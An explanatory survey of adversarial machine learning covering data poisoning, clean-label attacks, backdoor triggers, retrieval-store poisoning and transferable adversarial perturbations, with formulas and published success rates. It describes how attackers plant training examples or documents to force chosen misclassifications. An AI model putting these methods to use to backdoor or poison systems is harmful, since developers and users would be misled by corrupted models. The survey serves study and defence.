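# Data poisoning and small adversarial perturbations: how attackers force chosen misclassifications, and when the attacks carry between models

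## What the attacker changes and how success is counted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, which leaves them open to manipulation. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters some of the training examples so that the finished model makes the errors the attacker wants. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes and adds to an input before a finished model classifies it. Some newer systems look up documents before they answer, and an attacker who can plant a document may be able to change the answer.

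The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the evasion of spam filters to 2004 and the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. Their report, published by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, is meant to give the field a standard vocabulary.

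Attackers often cannot inspect the model they want to mislead. In those cases they rely largely on transfer, which is the success of an attack on a different model from the one used to compute it.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, x. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for research models, has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, so x contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. For example, x might be a photograph of a dog that an attacker wants the model to label "cat".

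The first and largest part of the classifier, the encoder, turns x into a shorter list of numbers called an embedding. In a well-trained encoder, pictures with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. A final layer then computes one score for each class. For "cat", it multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight that belongs to the cat class and adds up the results. A function called softmax converts the scores s into positive numbers that sum to one, which users often read as probabilities:

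p(cat) = exp(s_cat) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The model's answer is the class with the highest score. To get an image of a dog classified as a cat, the attacker only needs the cat score to be higher than every other score, even if the dog looks nothing like a cat.

Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives the correct label y. For a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives "dog" a probability of 0.01.

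The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss rises as each number it depends on rises. Those numbers include the model's weights and the picture's pixel values. During training, the developer holds the pictures fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and use it to change the picture. Someone who poisons training data changes the weights indirectly, by planting examples that alter the gradients used in training.

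### Changing the picture

Vassilev and colleagues call an attack on the input an evasion attack, and the altered input an adversarial example. If δ is the perturbation, that is, the list of changes to the pixel values, the attacker looks for a δ that makes the loss for the label "cat" as small as possible:

minimise L(f(x + δ), cat), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so the attacker maximises the loss for the correct label.

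The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the most that any single brightness value may change. Without it, the attacker could replace the whole image with a photograph of a cat. Researchers usually write the budget as a fraction of the brightness scale, so 16/255 means 16 of its 255 steps. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark covering more than a hundred attacks, uses 16/255. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) allows 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and only 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger pictures in a thousand classes. A brightness value of 120 may move to anything between 104 and 136 under a budget of 16/255, but only between 116 and 124 under 4/255, so results at different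 budgets describe attackers of different strength.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit pictures and observe the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 submissions. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights.

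An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model can still attack it by transfer. The attacker obtains or trains a surrogate model whose gradients are available, computes the perturbation on it, and submits the perturbed image to the victim. Fenaux and colleagues regard this as the most realistic threat. An owner can keep weights secret and limit queries, but a transfer attack needs only one submission and access to training data, which they describe as typically public. That is true of academic benchmarks, but developers of commercial models often keep their training data private, so the attacker has to guess which surrogate resembles the victim.

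The attack affects only the altered file. The model has not changed, so it will label the next photograph of the dog correctly unless the attacker alters that one too. The altered file can keep causing the misclassification for as long as the owner uses the same model.

### Changing the training data

The attacker can also act before the model is trained. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. An attacker who also controls the labels can simply add several copies of the dog photograph labelled "cat", and the model will learn the wrong answer. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example must carry a label that a human checker would accept, so the attacker has to alter pictures of real cats in ways that make the model more likely to classify that particular dog as "cat". This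 attack is harder, but more realistic when somebody else does the labelling.

Mislabelling therefore requires almost no knowledge, while clean-label methods generally involve a calculation. Since the victim's weights do not yet exist, the attacker typically performs this calculation on a surrogate model and relies on transfer. The attacker must control some of the data that the developer will collect, but does not need to control the photograph at the time of use. The exception is backdoors, which are learned rules that produce the attacker's output whenever a trigger, such as a small pattern, is present. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input.

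Poisoning can also be untargeted, making the model worse at everything. Such attacks usually show up in routine accuracy tests. Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice, because misclassifying one dog as a cat hardly changes the average accuracy.

Planted data has no effect until the developer next trains a model on it, and the effect then lasts as long as the resulting weights do. Deleting the planted pictures from the dataset does not repair a model that has already learned from them; the owner has to retrain it or remove their influence some other way. The effect may also carry over to models built from the original. Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained model, meaning they continue its training on a smaller dataset of their own, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through this step.

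### Changing what the model looks up

Suppose an animal shelter uses an assistant that searches a store of records before answering questions about the animals in its photographs. Vassilev and colleagues call this retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever converts the question and every stored document into embeddings, selects the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and passes them to the model with the question. An attacker who wants the dog listed as a cat can plant a record stating that the animal is a cat, without changing the photograph or the model.

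The planted record must rank among the few documents that the retriever selects, and it must then outweigh the model's other inputs, including the picture. The attacker therefore needs a fair idea of what users will ask. Knowledge of the retriever's encoder helps the record get selected, and knowledge of the answering model helps it outweigh the other inputs. The attacker also needs write access to some source that feeds the store, which could be an ordinary web page if the system searches the web. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability resource control, and they mention one method in which a single poisoned document was enough.

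The same authors point out that retrieval lets a system's knowledge change without retraining. The false record can therefore take effect as soon as the retriever can find it, and it stops affecting new answers once somebody deletes it, provided that no other part of the system has kept a copy.

### Which models share an exposure

To mislead many models at once, an attacker needs them to have something in common. A cluster is a group of models exposed to the same attack because they share a task, training data, starting weights, an encoder or a document store.

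A shared task is the weakest connection between models. Two companies may train dog-and-cat classifiers separately and still end up with models that misclassify the same perturbed picture. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers found that different models learned intersecting decision boundaries (the surfaces that separate inputs with one label from inputs with another) and thought that this made transfer easier. Shared training data is a stronger connection, particularly for poisoning, because many developers collect text and pictures from the same public websites. Models that start with weights from the same pre-trained model can inherit whatever an attacker put into that model.

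Products that contain the same unmodified encoder will compute the same embedding from the same perturbed picture, whatever their later parts do with it. Two systems from different developers can both retrieve the false record about the dog if they share a document store, even if their models have nothing else in common.

An attack can fail on a model that was exposed to it. A fine-tuned model may have lost the backdoor, and the same false record may mislead one model but not another. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the attack works on each model in a cluster, and interpret the results carefully.

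### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but papers define success differently. For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues use a common measure, the share of adversarial examples that the victim mislabels. This measure also counts mistakes the victim would have made without an attack, unless the researchers first remove the pictures it already gets wrong.

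Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on 181 models and reported error rates with and without an attack, which shows how much the attacks added. The defended ImageNet models, which other researchers had built to resist perturbations, mislabelled 28.34% of clean pictures. When the attacker used undefended surrogates, they mislabelled 30.04% on average, an increase of only 1.70 percentage points. For undefended models the error rate rose from 24.22% to 57.43%, so the attacks caused most of the errors. Under one attack, SSAH, some groups of models made slightly fewer errors than they did on clean pictures.

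Some of the success rates in Wang and colleagues' benchmark probably also include errors that the model would make without an attack. Replacing a basic iterative attack with a more elaborate version raised the success rate against VGG-16, an undefended network, from 36.5% to 84.7%. The same change raised the rate only from 39.7% to 43.6% against a model with adversarial training, which means that its developers had trained it on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Because the stronger attack made so little difference, the rate for this model probably consists mainly of its own errors.

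Targeted attacks suffer less from this problem, because a model seldom gives a clean dog picture the one label the attacker wanted. The number of classes matters more here. Random guessing would hit a chosen label 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, which has a thousand. A targeted success rate of 12% would be barely above chance on CIFAR-10 but 120 times chance on ImageNet. Real errors are not random, however. Models confuse dogs with cats more readily than with aeroplanes, so attacks are easier when the target class looks similar to the original. ImageNet also has separate classes for many dog breeds, so an untargeted attack there can count as a success when it only changes the label from one terrier breed to another.

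Targeted success rates are usually far lower than untargeted ones, so the two are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues tested an attack called MBA under both definitions. It misled ViT, a widely used image model, on 53.7% of pictures when any wrong label counted and on 14.8% when only the attacker's chosen label counted.

An average success rate can overstate transfer if it includes the surrogate, the model on which the attack was computed. Wang and colleagues include the surrogate in the averages in many of their tables. One targeted attack, SU, reached 100% on its surrogate and 6.2% on VGG-16, and its published average is 10.8%. Without the surrogate, the average over the other twelve models and defences is about 3.4%. An average also doesn't show how often the same picture fools several models. If an attack fools each of five models on half of the pictures, the share of pictures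 that fool all five could be anything from zero to a half.

When a model answers in free text, the evaluator must also decide what counts as "cat". A strict judge might require the word itself, while a lenient one, such as a program that scores how similar two descriptions are, might accept "a small furry pet on a sofa", which describes the dog equally well. This matters most for multimodal models, which take in pictures and reply in sentences. A sensible check is to run the judge on the model's answers to unaltered pictures and count how many it passes.

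Vassilev and colleagues describe results in the field as "routinely incomparable" because papers do not share assumptions and methods. Wang and colleagues found that some published attacks fail to beat older baselines when all are run under the same conditions. They also object that several studies test perturbed pictures as unrounded numbers, which an ordinary image file cannot store. They recommend saving each picture in a standard format before giving it to the victim model.

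Measured success rates can also be too low if the attacker in the experiment is weaker than a real one would be. Earlier evaluations used perturbations computed on undefended surrogates, even when the victim was defended. When Fenaux and colleagues also tried defended surrogates, the largest increase in defended victims' error rate that any attack caused on CIFAR-10 went from 4.61 to 17.19 percentage points.

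## 2006 to 2021: planted training examples that misplace a chosen input

### Worm signatures and spam filters

The first poisoning attacks worked against security programs that kept learning from network traffic. In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems that collected suspicious network messages and extracted the byte strings they had in common. A firewall could then use these strings as a signature to block a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. One such system, Polygraph, reportedly still worked when 80% of the messages in its collection were harmless ones included by mistake.

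Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, found that Polygraph coped much less well with deliberate mistakes. They designed a worm that sends a decoy along with every copy of itself. The decoy shares random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes the worm needs to break in. Polygraph groups messages whose shared strings are rarest in ordinary traffic, so it tends to pair each worm with its decoy and write a signature that describes the random strings. Making half the collection decoys was enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures.

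An operator could remove the decoys by checking that each collected message really is a worm. However, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed that correct labels do not solve the problem. In one of their attacks, the worm's author has a list of α useless strings and includes each one in a given copy with probability p. A signature built from s copies will contain every string that happens to appear in all of them, about αpˢ strings in total. A later copy escapes if it lacks any one of these, so the expected share of worms that escape is:

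1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 useless strings and p = 0.995, a signature built from 200 real worms would miss about 52% of later ones. Newsome and colleagues calculate that these methods would let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph could normally stop it at 0.5%. Every training example was a real worm with the right label, so this attack was a forerunner of clean-label poisoning.

Spam filters had the same weakness. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If a is the share of spam emails that contain the word, and b is the share of legitimate emails that contain it, then the basic score is:

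score = a / (a + b)

The filter adjusts the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the most telling words into a single score for the email, between 0 and 1. By default it accepts emails that score up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest as "unsure".

The attacker sends emails full of words that the victim's legitimate mail is likely to contain. The victim correctly marks these emails as spam, and the filter learns to treat their words as signs of spam. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and a company's name appears in five legitimate emails and one spam email. The name's basic spam score is 0.17. After the filter learns from 101 attack emails containing the name, the score is 0.95. A common word that appeared in 500 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails would also start at 0.17, but the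 same number of attack emails containing it would raise its score only to 0.28. Rare words are therefore the easiest to poison, and they are often the ones that distinguish one email from another.

Nelson and colleagues could work out the best attack without any search. The attack emails change each word's score separately, and raising a word's score never lowers an email's score, so the attacker should include every word that might appear. When they filled the attack emails with the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of newsgroup posts, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, even though the attacker controlled only 1% of the training emails. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training mail.

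The same paper includes a targeted version, in which the attacker wants the victim to miss a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and correctly guessed only 30% of the words in the target. This changed how SpamBayes classified 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) The researchers also tried a defence that rejects any training email that makes the filter noticeably worse on other mail. It caught all the dictionary emails but couldn't distinguish the targeted ones from ordinary spam, because their effect shows up only on an email that hasn't arrived yet.

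### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Most classifiers are more complex than SpamBayes, and the effect of a planted example on them depends on all the other examples. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to calculate a harmful example despite this. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between them. The attacker takes a picture from one class, labels it as the other, and repeatedly changes its pixel values in the direction that most increases the retrained SVM's loss on a separate set of examples.

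To find that direction, the attacker needs to know how the boundary would move if the planted picture changed slightly. For an SVM, the attacker can calculate this exactly by differentiating a known set of equations that the trained boundary always satisfies. The result is only valid for small changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the boundary, and repeats.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training pictures. In their example runs, a single planted picture raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, considerably more than flipping a random picture's label did. They note that the results varied a lot between runs, probably because the datasets were so small. They gave the attacker a lot of help, including the full training data and control over the planted picture's label. The attack aimed to cause as many errors as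 possible, not to choose which pictures the SVM would get wrong.

The same approach can describe an attack on one chosen input. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a particular photograph of a dog, t, as "cat". If D is the clean training data and P is the set of planted examples, the attacker's problem is:

choose P to minimise L(f(t; θ_P), cat)

where θ_P = the weights that minimise the training loss on D and P together

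This is a bilevel optimisation. The attacker chooses the examples, P, at the outer level, and the victim's training sets the weights at the inner level. The attacker must also keep P within limits, such as a maximum number of examples, a perturbation budget, or a requirement that every label look correct.

This problem is hard even for very simple models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They proved that it is NP-complete to find the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier both fits the changed labels and gives the attacker's answer for one chosen input. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt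 that one exists.

Gupta and colleagues therefore calculated bounds on the minimum number of labels to change. To get an upper bound, they add many copies of the chosen input, with the attacker's label, to the training data and train a classifier on the result. The labels to change are those of the original examples that this classifier gets wrong. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels out of more than a thousand was enough to allow the answer "4". Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. The average lower bound was less than one label on 11 of the datasets, so the true minimum could be much smaller than the upper bounds.

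These numbers show that a suitable linear classifier exists, but the victim's training may well produce a different one, so this few changes might not mislead a real model. When the researchers retrained models on the changed digit labels (about 11 of 1,404 on average), the models gave only 17% of the test pictures the attacker's chosen label. On a dataset of film reviews, the attack worked 99% of the time, but it required changing about a quarter of the labels.

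The two-level problem takes much more computation with neural networks. Testing one set of planted pictures requires training a network, which can take days for a large model. Improving the pictures requires knowing how the final weights depend on every planted pixel. The attacker could differentiate the equations that the final weights satisfy, as Biggio and colleagues did, but for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network with about 11 million weights, that calculation involves a matrix with more than 100 trillion entries. The attacker could instead trace the effect of each pixel through every step of training, which means storing or recomputing thousands of intermediate versions of the network. Either calculation would also apply to only one training run. The victim will start from different random weights and read the data in a different order, so the resulting network will be different.

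Attackers have responded by approximating the inner level. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) looks only a few training steps ahead and averages the result over several surrogate networks at different stages of training. Other methods described below replace the inner level with a simpler goal. Basic backdoor attacks don't need to solve the two-level problem.

### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the standard version of this attack on neural networks. The attacker picks a target class and a trigger, such as a small bright square in the corner of the picture. The attacker then adds the trigger to some training pictures, changes their labels to the target class, and puts them into the training data. The network learns to recognise the usual classes, but also learns to associate the trigger with the target class. Because the trigger predicts the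 target label so reliably, the attacker doesn't have to calculate anything about the network's weights.

Two measurements describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary pictures that the network labels correctly, and it should stay close to that of an unpoisoned network for the attack to go unnoticed. The attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's label. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues reported an attack success rate above 99%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. They also built a detector of American traffic signs that mistook stop signs with a small sticker for speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time.

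They then retrained the traffic sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The trigger sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. This shows that some of the damage can pass to a new model through shared weights, but the attacker lost control over which wrong label the network gave.

A formula in *DSA*, by Wang, Li and Wong (2026), helps to explain why a backdoor can coexist with good clean accuracy. Suppose that the attacker poisons a share ρ of the training data, and that the network learns the data perfectly. Take a picture that an unpoisoned network would never assign to the target class. If p is how common such pictures are in the clean data, and q is how common they are among the triggered ones, then the poisoned network gives the target class a probability of:

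ρq / ((1 − ρ)p + ρq)

With ρ at 1%, a picture that is equally common in both groups gets a probability of 1%, so the network's behaviour on ordinary pictures barely changes. A picture that is 1,000 times more common among the triggered ones gets 91%. Hardly any ordinary photographs have a bright square in the same corner, so almost none offset the effect of the planted pictures.

BadNets plants labels that are plainly wrong, so anyone who looks at the stop signs labelled as speed limits will notice. Like other backdoors, it also requires the attacker to control the input that the trained model later receives. Clean-label attacks on a chosen input avoid both problems, but they again require a calculation on a surrogate model.

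### Clean-label attacks: colliding with the target

*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents a clean-label attack on transfer learning, in which a developer takes someone else's trained encoder and trains only a new final layer. Because the encoder does not change, the attacker can use it to predict each picture's embedding exactly.

The attacker starts with the photograph of the dog, t, and an ordinary picture of a cat, b, called the base. If φ(x) is the embedding of a picture x, the attacker looks for a picture that minimises:

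‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the planted picture's embedding towards that of the dog. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the cat, and β sets the balance between them. The result looks like a cat to a person, who will label it as one, but has nearly the same embedding as the dog. When the developer trains the final layer, that layer has to put this embedding on the cat side of the boundary, and the dog usually ends up there as well. The researchers called this a feature collision.

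In the main experiment, the developer trained a classifier on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish, using the InceptionV3 encoder. Adding a single planted picture made the classifier mislabel the target in all 1,099 attempts, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack had no fixed perturbation budget, since β only discourages large changes. The attacker also had the developer's exact encoder, so this result is not evidence about transfer.

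The attack became much harder when the developer trained the encoder too, because the encoder learned to move the planted picture back among the other cats and away from the target dog. Shafahi and colleagues responded by planting about 50 pictures and blending a faint copy of the dog into each one, which made it harder for the encoder to separate them from the target. Even then, the developer's training started from weights that the attacker had used, rather than from random ones.

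### Surrounding the target

A collision in one encoder is often not a collision in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to make the attack less sensitive to this. Their method uses several planted pictures, p₁ to p_k, and arranges them so that their embeddings surround the target's. In mathematical terms, the target's embedding should be a weighted average of the others:

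φ(t) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + c_kφ(p_k), where no c is negative and they add up to 1

This works because the final layer is linear, so the score it gives to a weighted average of embeddings is the same weighted average of their scores. If every planted picture scores higher for "cat" than for "dog", so does any point in the region between their embeddings, called a convex polytope. The planted pictures do not have to match the target closely as long as their embeddings surround the target's.

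The attacker calculates the pictures on several surrogate encoders and tries to satisfy the condition in all of them. Zhu and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off random parts of each surrogate during the calculation, to imitate a larger collection of encoders. With five planted pictures in a training set of 500 and a budget of about 25/255, they reported success rates of over 50% on networks they had not used in the calculation. That budget is fairly large, and the victims were still fine-tuning pre-trained networks on a very small dataset.

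Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this method often leaves the target near the edge of the polytope. The calculation stops improving the pictures once the target is just inside, so a slightly different encoder can put it outside again. They fixed all the weights at 1/k, which forces the target towards the centre. They reported a success rate 26.75% higher than the earlier method's when the victim fine-tuned the whole network, and the calculation was 12 times faster. They also calculated planted pictures from several photographs of the same object, which made the attack more likely to work on a new photograph of it. This helps because an attacker often can't know exactly which picture the model will receive.

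### Matching the gradient

These attacks rely on the victim starting with an encoder similar to the attacker's. A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights, so the attacker has no embedding to target. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead targeted the training process directly in *Witches' Brew*.

The attacker would ideally plant the dog's photograph with the label "cat". Training on that example would produce a certain gradient, and following it would teach the network to make the desired mistake. A clean-label attack rules out that label, so the attacker alters real pictures of cats until training on them produces a gradient that points in nearly the same direction:

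minimise 1 − cos(∇L(f(t), cat), Σⱼ ∇L(f(pⱼ), cat))

∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and cos measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. Each planted picture pⱼ shows a cat, is correctly labeled, and has been altered within the perturbation budget. When the victim's training lowers the loss on these pictures, it also tends to lower the loss for calling the dog a cat.

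The attacker trains a surrogate once, then keeps its weights fixed while adjusting the pictures. This avoids the retraining after every change that made the two-level problem require so much computation. The method depends on the gradients staying aligned in the victim's network throughout a training run that the attacker never sees. Geiping and colleagues give some theoretical reasons why this can work, but experiments are needed to show whether it does in a given case.

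Because the attack needed little computation, they could use it on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset, which they describe as a first for this kind of attack. They altered about 1,300 of the 1.3 million training images (0.1%), changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

They also tried a commercial service, Google Cloud AutoML, which trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the architecture or the training method. They computed the poisoned pictures on ResNet-18, again altering 0.1% of ImageNet, but raised the budget to 32/255, four times that of their other ImageNet attack. The attacker's label was among the model's five highest-scoring answers in all five runs, but it was the top answer in only one, and a targeted attack usually counts as successful only if the label comes top. *MetaPoison* had already reported successful attacks on models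 trained by the same service. Poison prepared on another model can therefore work against the service, but a handful of runs on one target gives only a rough idea of how often.

### The retest

By 2020 several clean-label attacks had shown impressive results, but their designers had tested them on different victim models and datasets, with different limits on how much the attacker could change. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) retested them under common conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and found that many were fragile. Success rates often dropped when the victim used a different optimiser or trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each picture, which is standard practice. The percentage of poisoned data was also a poor guide to an attack's strength, because success rates changed when the training set was enlarged and the percentage stayed the same.

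They then built a benchmark that tested every attack on the same 100 combinations of target and planted pictures. The budget was 8/255, and attackers could alter 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, which was 25 of 2,500 pictures for transfer learning and 500 of 50,000 for training from scratch. The table below gives the share of attempts in which the target received the attacker's label. The last column averages the results over three architectures.

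| Attack | Victim uses the attacker's encoder | Victim uses a different encoder | Victim trains from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% |

Bullseye Polytope was clearly the best of the three collision-based attacks when the attacker had the victim's encoder, but its advantage almost disappeared with a different encoder. Some of the successes with a different encoder may be errors that the victim would have made without any poison, which would explain why three such different attacks had similar success rates. Bullseye Polytope probably did so much worse than in its original tests partly because those tests allowed changes about three times as large.

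Gradient matching was the only one of these attacks that worked reasonably often against victims that trained from scratch, so training from scratch was no longer a reliable protection. However, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the architecture. It reached 45% on ResNet-18, which Geiping and colleagues had used as their standard surrogate. An unfamiliar architecture still protected the victim most of the time, with success rates of only 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11.

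*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended gradient matching to backdoors. Earlier clean-label backdoors had also done badly in the benchmark when victims trained from scratch. The new attack periodically retrained the surrogate while adjusting the pictures, to account for how the poison had already changed the network. It also favoured altering the pictures with the most influence on training. The trigger did not appear in the training data, but the attack still worked on networks trained from scratch, including networks that the attacker could not inspect.

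### Evaluations in 2026

Recent tests suggest that crude backdoors carry between models more easily than the sophisticated attacks on a chosen input. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) used two datasets of small grey pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They added a white three-by-three-pixel square to some of the training pictures and relabelled them, much as in BadNets. They then trained three quite different kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

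The attack succeeded on at least 96.7% of triggered pictures in every case. The random forest trained on digits was the most accurate model before the attack, at 94.75%. With 5% of its training data poisoned, its accuracy was 94.8%, and it gave the attacker's label to every triggered picture. But when the researchers gave random wrong labels to 20% of the digits, the accuracy of logistic regression fell by 7 percentage points. The attack didn't use a surrogate to calculate the planted pictures, so it didn't depend on the victim's architecture. However, the lowest poisoning rate in the study was 5%, many times the rate in the attacks on ImageNet, and the models were far simpler than modern neural networks.

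Poisoning can also follow from an attack on a finished model. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to modify malicious Windows programs so that they would evade a detector. They then considered a developer who uses a different detector to label new programs before training on them. If the modified programs also fool that detector, they enter the training data labeled "harmless".

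In the most striking result, mislabelled programs made up only 0.5% of the training data, but the share of modified malware that the retrained detector missed rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Its F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, stayed at 0.996 on ordinary test data. The outcome depended on how often the labelling detector mislabelled the added programs, and therefore on transfer from one detector to another. When it mislabelled no more than 10% of them, the new data generally made the retrained detector better at catching modified malware. From 20% upwards, the new data made it worse.

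The researchers warn that this dataset contains many similar programs. A model trained on its clean version detected only 28% of the malware in a second, more varied collection, so the 92.8% result may not be typical. On the varied collection, the unpoisoned model already missed 72.9% of modified malware, and mislabelled programs raised that share.

It is less clear how long a backdoor survives after someone else takes over the model. Wang and colleagues report in *DSA* that existing backdoors often succeed more than 99% of the time at first, but that their success rates drop to near zero after a defender fine-tunes the model on clean data with methods designed to remove them. They argue that the clean pictures in such a defence only correct the network's behaviour on similar pictures. Their attack therefore calculates a separate trigger for each picture, which moves the picture to a region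 where clean pictures are rare. After fine-tuning, its success rates were 50 to 85 percentage points higher than those of the strongest earlier attacks. In most of their experiments, though, the attacker calculated the triggers on the same architecture that the victim used. The exception was TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the attacker used a smaller network from the same family as the victim's.

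## 2013 to 2017: perturbations computed on one model that fool another

### The discovery

An attacker with no access to the training data can still alter the pictures that a finished model receives. Spammers had long disguised their emails in a similar way. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that even a good neural network can give two almost identical pictures different labels, which researchers in the field had generally assumed would not happen. The paper called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

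They took a correctly labelled picture x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l

‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures the overall size of the change and sets no limit for any single pixel value. Finding the exact answer is hard for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum of two terms instead:

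c‖r‖ + L(f(x + r), l)

The first term penalizes large changes, and the second is the loss for the wrong label they wanted. They tried different values of c to find a small change that still produced that label. They had the network's weights, so this was a white-box attack.

This worked for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet, labelled every photograph in one set "ostrich" after changes averaging about 1.7 steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

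To test whether such a precise perturbation depends on the random details of one training run, the researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. They computed perturbations just large enough to fool one model on every picture, then gave the altered pictures to other models. A network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the pictures altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units. In the opposite direction, the rate was only 6.6%. Both networks labelled all of the original pictures correctly, and larger random noise produced no errors, so the perturbations caused these mistakes.

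Other results from the same test are less impressive than they look. One heavily constrained linear classifier mislabelled 21% to 35% of the transferred pictures, but it already mislabelled 21% of the clean ones. Perturbations computed on that classifier fooled the two neural networks almost half the time, but they were more than twice as large as those computed on the networks.

Szegedy and colleagues then tested whether the effect depended on shared training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures in half, then trained two networks of different designs on one half and a third network on the other. All three mislabelled about 2% of clean test pictures. The table shows how often a perturbation computed on one network fooled another.

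| Surrogate and victim | Smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate | Perturbation enlarged by about two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, different design | 6–26% | 96–98% |
| Different training data, same design | 6–8% | 27–43% |
| Different training data, different design | 5–8% | 22–50% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2–3% | 3% |

The smallest perturbations fooled a network trained on different pictures only slightly more often than random noise did. Modestly larger ones fooled it much more often, probably because the smallest perturbations only just cross the surrogate's decision boundary and the victim's boundary is in a slightly different place. At the larger size, sharing training data mattered much more than sharing a design, although three small networks are not much evidence for a general rule.

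### The linear argument

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets among all possible images, close to nearly every ordinary picture but almost never containing one. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this could not easily explain transfer. If the pockets came from the quirks of one complicated function, there would be no reason for another network to have them in the same places. They proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

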